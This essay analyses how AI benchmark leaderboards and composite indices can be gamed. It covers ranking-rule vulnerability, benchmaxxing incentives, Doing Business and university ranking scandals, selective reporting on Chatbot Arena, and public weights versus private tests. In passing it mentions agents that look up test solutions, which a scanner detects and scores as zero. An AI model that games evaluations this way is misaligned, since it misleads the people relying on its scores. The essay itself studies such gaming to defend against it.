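Suppose a model is 10 points behind on the average of five tasks, and could gain 45, 30, 20, 10 and 5 points on them. It needs 5 × 10 = 50 more points in total. The largest gain is too small, but the largest two add up to 75, so training on two tasks is enough. For a weighted index, the developer multiplies each gain by its weight, then adds the largest results until they reach the 10-point gap.

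Under mean win rate, further gains on a task don't count once the model has passed its rivals, so the developer has to beat many rivals on many tasks instead of winning a few tasks by a huge margin.

They ran the calculation on two sets of test questions for language models, with no agents involved. MMLU covers 57 school and professional subjects, with results for 22 models. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tasks, with results for 4,507 models. They took each model in turn as the one that its developer wants to put first:

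| Ranking rule | MMLU: median tasks needed | BIG-Bench Hard: median tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

By these medians, mean win rate was the hardest rule to game on both benchmarks, and the mean was the easiest on MMLU. But the medians describe a mid-table model, and few people would bother to cheat a model from 2,000th place to first. Gordienko and colleagues also report how many models could reach first place by training on at most five tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, this was 0.98% of models under the mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. So for models close enough to the top to win this way, mean win rate was harder to game than the mean but easier than pairwise majority. On MMLU the figures were 14% under the mean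 and 5% under mean win rate, but that is a difference of only two models out of 22.

The calculation assumes, in the developer's favor, that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100%, never lowers its scores on other tasks, and costs the same for every task. In practice, training on leaked data may raise the score by less and may lower scores on other tasks, so a cheating developer would usually need more tasks than the table shows.

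Relaxing these assumptions would probably affect the mean more than mean win rate, because a developer gaming the mean needs the full size of each gain, while one gaming win rates only needs to pass the other models. The advantage of mean win rate might therefore be smaller with realistic gains, though Gordienko and colleagues didn't test this.

Under mean win rate, adding new models can change the order of existing ones, so a developer that can't raise its own model's results might still improve its rank by entering several weak models that happen to help it.

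### When every developer responds

Gordienko and colleagues hold every other model fixed while one developer cheats. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, let all the developers respond to one another. In their game, the benchmark's designer first chooses how to evaluate, and the developers then compete simultaneously. Each developer has a model of unknown quality and can inflate its score by spending on improvements that help only on the benchmark (benchmaxxing). Chen and colleagues study whether the game settles into an equilibrium, where no developer wants to change its spending, and whether the final ranking reflects the models' real quality.

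Spending on tuning might not settle at a stable level. For example, suppose two developers have equally good models, first place is worth $10 million, and each $1 million of tuning buys one point. If neither spends anything, either can win by spending $1 million. The other then spends $2 million, and so on. When the bids approach $10 million, the loser is better off spending nothing. The winner then needs only $1 million to win, so the bidding starts again. At any moment the ranking shows who spent more, not whose model is better.

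Developers also differ in what they are good at. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models them as investing in several abilities at different costs, and examines when those differences keep them specialised even when one evaluation ranks them all. It also studies how followers catch up and how the top becomes crowded. If a popular index leads developers to build similar models with similar scores, it makes rank flips easier.

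### Countries and universities

Indices of countries and universities have a much longer record of gaming than AI leaderboards. The best-documented case is Doing Business, the World Bank's annual ranking of 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank gave equal weight to ten topics, such as starting a business and paying taxes, and published the formula.

Governments used the Doing Business index to set targets. In May 2012 Vladimir Putin signed a decree ordering that Russia rise from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. It reached 28th in the final edition, Doing Business 2020. In countries of more than 100 million people, the index covered only the two largest business cities, so Russia's score came from Moscow and St Petersburg. A government could raise its country's rank considerably by changing the rules that the index measured in the cities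 it covered.

Some of these reforms surely helped businesses, but the index mostly recorded formal rules. In 2015, the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared its figures with what firms reported from experience, such as how long a construction permit took, and found little relationship between the two.

The World Bank's own staff caused the scandal that ended its Doing Business ranking. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the bank had hired to investigate, reported on the 2018 edition. The draft put China 85th, down from 78th the year before, while the bank was seeking China's support for a capital increase. Staff looked for ways to change the method, then altered China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. The changes raised China's score by less than one point and returned it to 78th. WilmerHale traced them to pressure from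 senior leadership. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, disputed the findings. The bank discontinued the ranking on the day the report came out.

An index's publisher can also change a country's rank by changing the method, even if the data stay the same. Chile's rank fell under one president and rose under another, and in 2018 Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development showed that changes in the World Bank's method explained most of the swings. An audit for the bank found no sign of deliberate manipulation, but Chilean politicians had already used the rankings in arguments about the country's business climate.

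Universities can also supply false data. *U.S. News & World Report*, an American magazine, ranks universities with published weights, using figures that many universities report themselves. Columbia University reached second place in the 2022 edition. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, published an investigation showing that several of the university's figures didn't match other public records. For class size, which had 8% of the weight, Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. In September it corrected this to 57.1%, and *U.S. News* ranked it 18th in the next edition.

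Other universities have raised the same number without misreporting it. In 2009 Catherine Watt, who had worked on institutional research at Clemson University, described how the university trimmed classes of 20 to 25 students to just under 20, while letting larger ones grow. The reported figure was true, but students in the bigger classes were worse off.

The cases differ in who acted and what they changed:

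| Who acted | What they changed | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The ranked | Real conditions, where the index measures them | Russia's target, Clemson's class sizes |
| The ranked | The data they report | Columbia |
| The ranker | The data | China in Doing Business 2018 |
| The ranker | The method | Chile in Doing Business |

These problems need different remedies. Independent measurement would have stopped Columbia's misreporting but not Clemson's trimming. It wouldn't have helped with Doing Business either, because the World Bank already collected its own data. Someone outside the bank would have needed to check its work.

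### Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case in AI is selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a voting leaderboard later renamed LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few providers could test several private variants of a model before its release and publish only the best result. Meta tested the most, with 27 private variants before it made one model public in second place. The paper also found that Arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them from the leaderboard.

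The winner's curse applies here too. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants will, on average, score about two standard errors above its true level by luck alone. If the standard error is 5 points, that is about 10 points. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. But the chosen variant's score is still partly luck, and readers who don't know about the other 26 can't allow for it.

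Providers chose which scores to publish, and Arena's rules allowed it. LMArena disputed that this was unfair and said that any provider could submit more models for testing.

Developers can also raise a model's rank by adding entrants, without relying on luck. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested the effect of adding ten copies of whichever existing model most helps a target model. Most targets rose one to seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th. Including or leaving out a single family of models also moved other models by up to four places, and 42% of models could gain at least one place this way. Removing an equal number of votes at random often had a similar effect, but for 38% of models the choice of family did more than random removal could.

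*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes a correction in which each provider ranks its own models from best to worst, and no model can score higher than one its provider ranked above it. If a provider enters 27 copies of a model, its top score is then that of the copy it ranked first, even if another copy gets lucky.

The correction works only if providers rank their own models honestly, and sometimes they have a reason not to. Suppose a provider has a closed model that can't win the overall leaderboard and a slightly weaker open model that could win the leaderboard for open models. If the provider ranks the closed model higher and that model gets an unluckily low score, the open model's score drops too. The provider might therefore rank the open model first. The paper proposes overriding the provider's ranking once there are enough votes to order the two models confidently.

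Entering copies later can't change a model's rating on AA-Briefcase, the only Intelligence Index component with an Elo rating, because Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model.

### Public weights and private tests

Artificial Analysis has responded to the risk of gaming by keeping its weights public and hiding more of its tests. In a held-out test, the benchmark's owner keeps the questions or answers private so that developers can't train on them. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis raised the weight of held-out tests from 20% of the index to 40%, citing gaming by labs. It raised the weight to 45% later that month and to 60% in version 5.

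| Version | Held-out share | Components with private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|
| v4.1, June | 20% | AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| v4.2, September | 40% | AA-Omniscience 15%, AA-Briefcase 15%, CritPt 10% |
| v4.3, September | 45% | The same, plus AutomationBench-AA 5% |
| v5, October | 60% | The same, plus FrontierCode 15% |

(The 20% is rounded. AA-Omniscience and CritPt together had 18% in v4.1.) Most of the increase came from adding new private tests, but seven points of the rise in v4.2 came from giving more weight to the two existing ones. A component's weight on this index therefore reflects both how much the ability matters and how hard the test is to cheat on. Resistance to cheating is a sensible reason to raise a weight, but a buyer who assumes the weights measure only importance wouldn't know it was a factor.

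The remaining 40% consists of Terminal-Bench-Science, Terminal-Bench 4.0, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, whose tasks are public. Gordienko and colleagues' method can be used to estimate how much a developer could gain by training on them. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 12 points to catch the leader. Perfect scores would add 0.15 × 66 = 9.9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and 0.10 × 63 = 6.3 on HLE-Diamond, for a total of 16.2. Training on the two tests wouldn't work perfectly, and a model that scored 100% on a test where the best rival had 63% would attract attention. But a developer three points behind would need a much smaller gain, which would look like ordinary progress.

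Private tests also have limits. To test a closed model, Artificial Analysis has to send the tasks to the developer's servers, so a developer that kept and searched its logs could find them. Keeping the answers private still gives some protection, although a developer could pay experts to solve the tasks.

A developer can also train on similar tasks without seeing the real ones. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of AA-Briefcase, the instructions it gives to agents, and the names of the models that judge their work. Outsiders can use this information to check the method, and a developer can use it to train its model to score well with the same judges, for example on how professional a document looks. Artificial Analysis uses three judges for each verdict to reduce bias towards models from a judge's own family, but a developer could train with all three.

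Comparing scores on public and private questions is a good way to detect training on test data. In October Artificial Analysis released a new public sample of AA-Omniscience and compared 86 models' scores on it with their scores on the private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. This doesn't rule out cheating, because the public questions were new and Artificial Analysis had chosen them to match the private ones, but it is a useful baseline. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained on them, deliberately or not.

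Artificial Analysis also checks how agents reach their answers. On FrontierCode, an attempt scores zero if a scanner finds that the agent looked up the solution.

### Has anyone gamed the weights?

The documented AI cases involve test content or selective reporting. OpenAI found that models can reproduce some SWE-bench Verified fixes from memory, and providers published the best of several private variants on Chatbot Arena. There doesn't seem to be a published case of an AI developer tuning a model to a composite index's weights, the way Russia and Clemson targeted the weights of the indexes that ranked them.

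A lack of public examples would be weak evidence that developers don't train for an index's weights. Developers rarely explain how they divide their training budgets, and a lab that worked on terminal tasks because of their weight would look the same as one that did so because customers wanted them. Developers are also well able to raise scores. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that researchers have "a much clearer playbook" for it than for building meaningful benchmarks.

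Outsiders could test whether developers follow the weights, because Artificial Analysis still runs some tests after removing them from the index. GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks, had 20% of the weight in June and has none now. If developers follow the weights, progress on GDPval-AA should slow relative to similar tests that stayed in the index. The comparison would need care, since Artificial Analysis may drop a test because models had stopped improving on it, but it would be better evidence than anything available now.

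Developers could also try to influence the weights. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models firms that work to shift a benchmark's weights towards the items they are best at. It proves that, in its model, the incentive to do this grows with the stakes attached to the scores and with how easily outsiders can influence the design. The paper doesn't report a real case. It also points out that whoever produces a benchmark can shape the results without changing the weights afterwards.

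### Would secret weights help?

Hiding the weights to prevent gaming is hard, because anyone with the composite and component scores of enough models can work the weights out. The Intelligence Index has ten weighted parts, counting accuracy and hallucination separately, and the weights add up to 1, so nine models with different strengths would be enough if the published scores were exact. Because the totals are rounded to whole points, an outsider would need more models, but Artificial Analysis has tested dozens. To keep the weights secret, it would have to hide the component scores too, and readers would then be unable to apply their own weights.

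Developers can also respond to an index without knowing its weights. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI companies that can see their benchmark scores but not how much each benchmark rewards each of six abilities. On average, the benchmarks overweight reasoning and coding compared with what the simulated customers need, and underweight communication early on and safety later. A company that follows its scores therefore invests in a different mix of abilities from the one its customers want. Keeping the weights secret makes them harder to exploit precisely, but it doesn't bring them closer to what customers need.

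Random weights have a similar problem. If a leaderboard draws its weights at random after developers submit their models, a model's expected score equals its score under the average weights. A developer that wants the highest expected score will therefore do exactly what it would do if the leaderboard had published those averages. Random weights change behaviour only if developers dislike risk, in which case they would avoid weak spots that an unlucky draw might expose. That might be good, but the winner would partly depend on luck.

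Frequent changes to the weights give developers less time to exploit any one version. The weights or tests in the Intelligence Index changed four times between June and October 2026. Developers have little reason to train a model for a particular set of weights that may change before the model's release.

But frequent changes also give the ranker more power, as Chile's case shows. Every revision favours somebody, and the ranker decides when it happens. Artificial Analysis said in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches. That policy is considerate, but it lets a private company decide which models are ranked under the old rules and which under the new. If the weights were secret, outsiders couldn't tell a fair revision from one requested by a favoured developer.

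The main drawback of secret weights is that they make an index's publisher less accountable. Because Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, anyone can calculate that refusing every AA-Omniscience question earns five points, and ask the company to change the formula. WilmerHale could reconstruct what happened to China's ranking because it had access to the World Bank's records, but readers of a secret index have no such access.

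Public weights with private tests are therefore the better combination. Developers can still optimize for the weights, but if the weights are sensible, this mostly produces better agents, whereas training on the test answers raises scores without improving the agent. Private tests need checks because outsiders can't see faulty questions or favouritism towards a developer. An independent auditor could inspect the tasks and rerun a sample of the evaluations. The index's owner could also announce revisions on a fixed schedule and publish every model's score under both the old and new rules.
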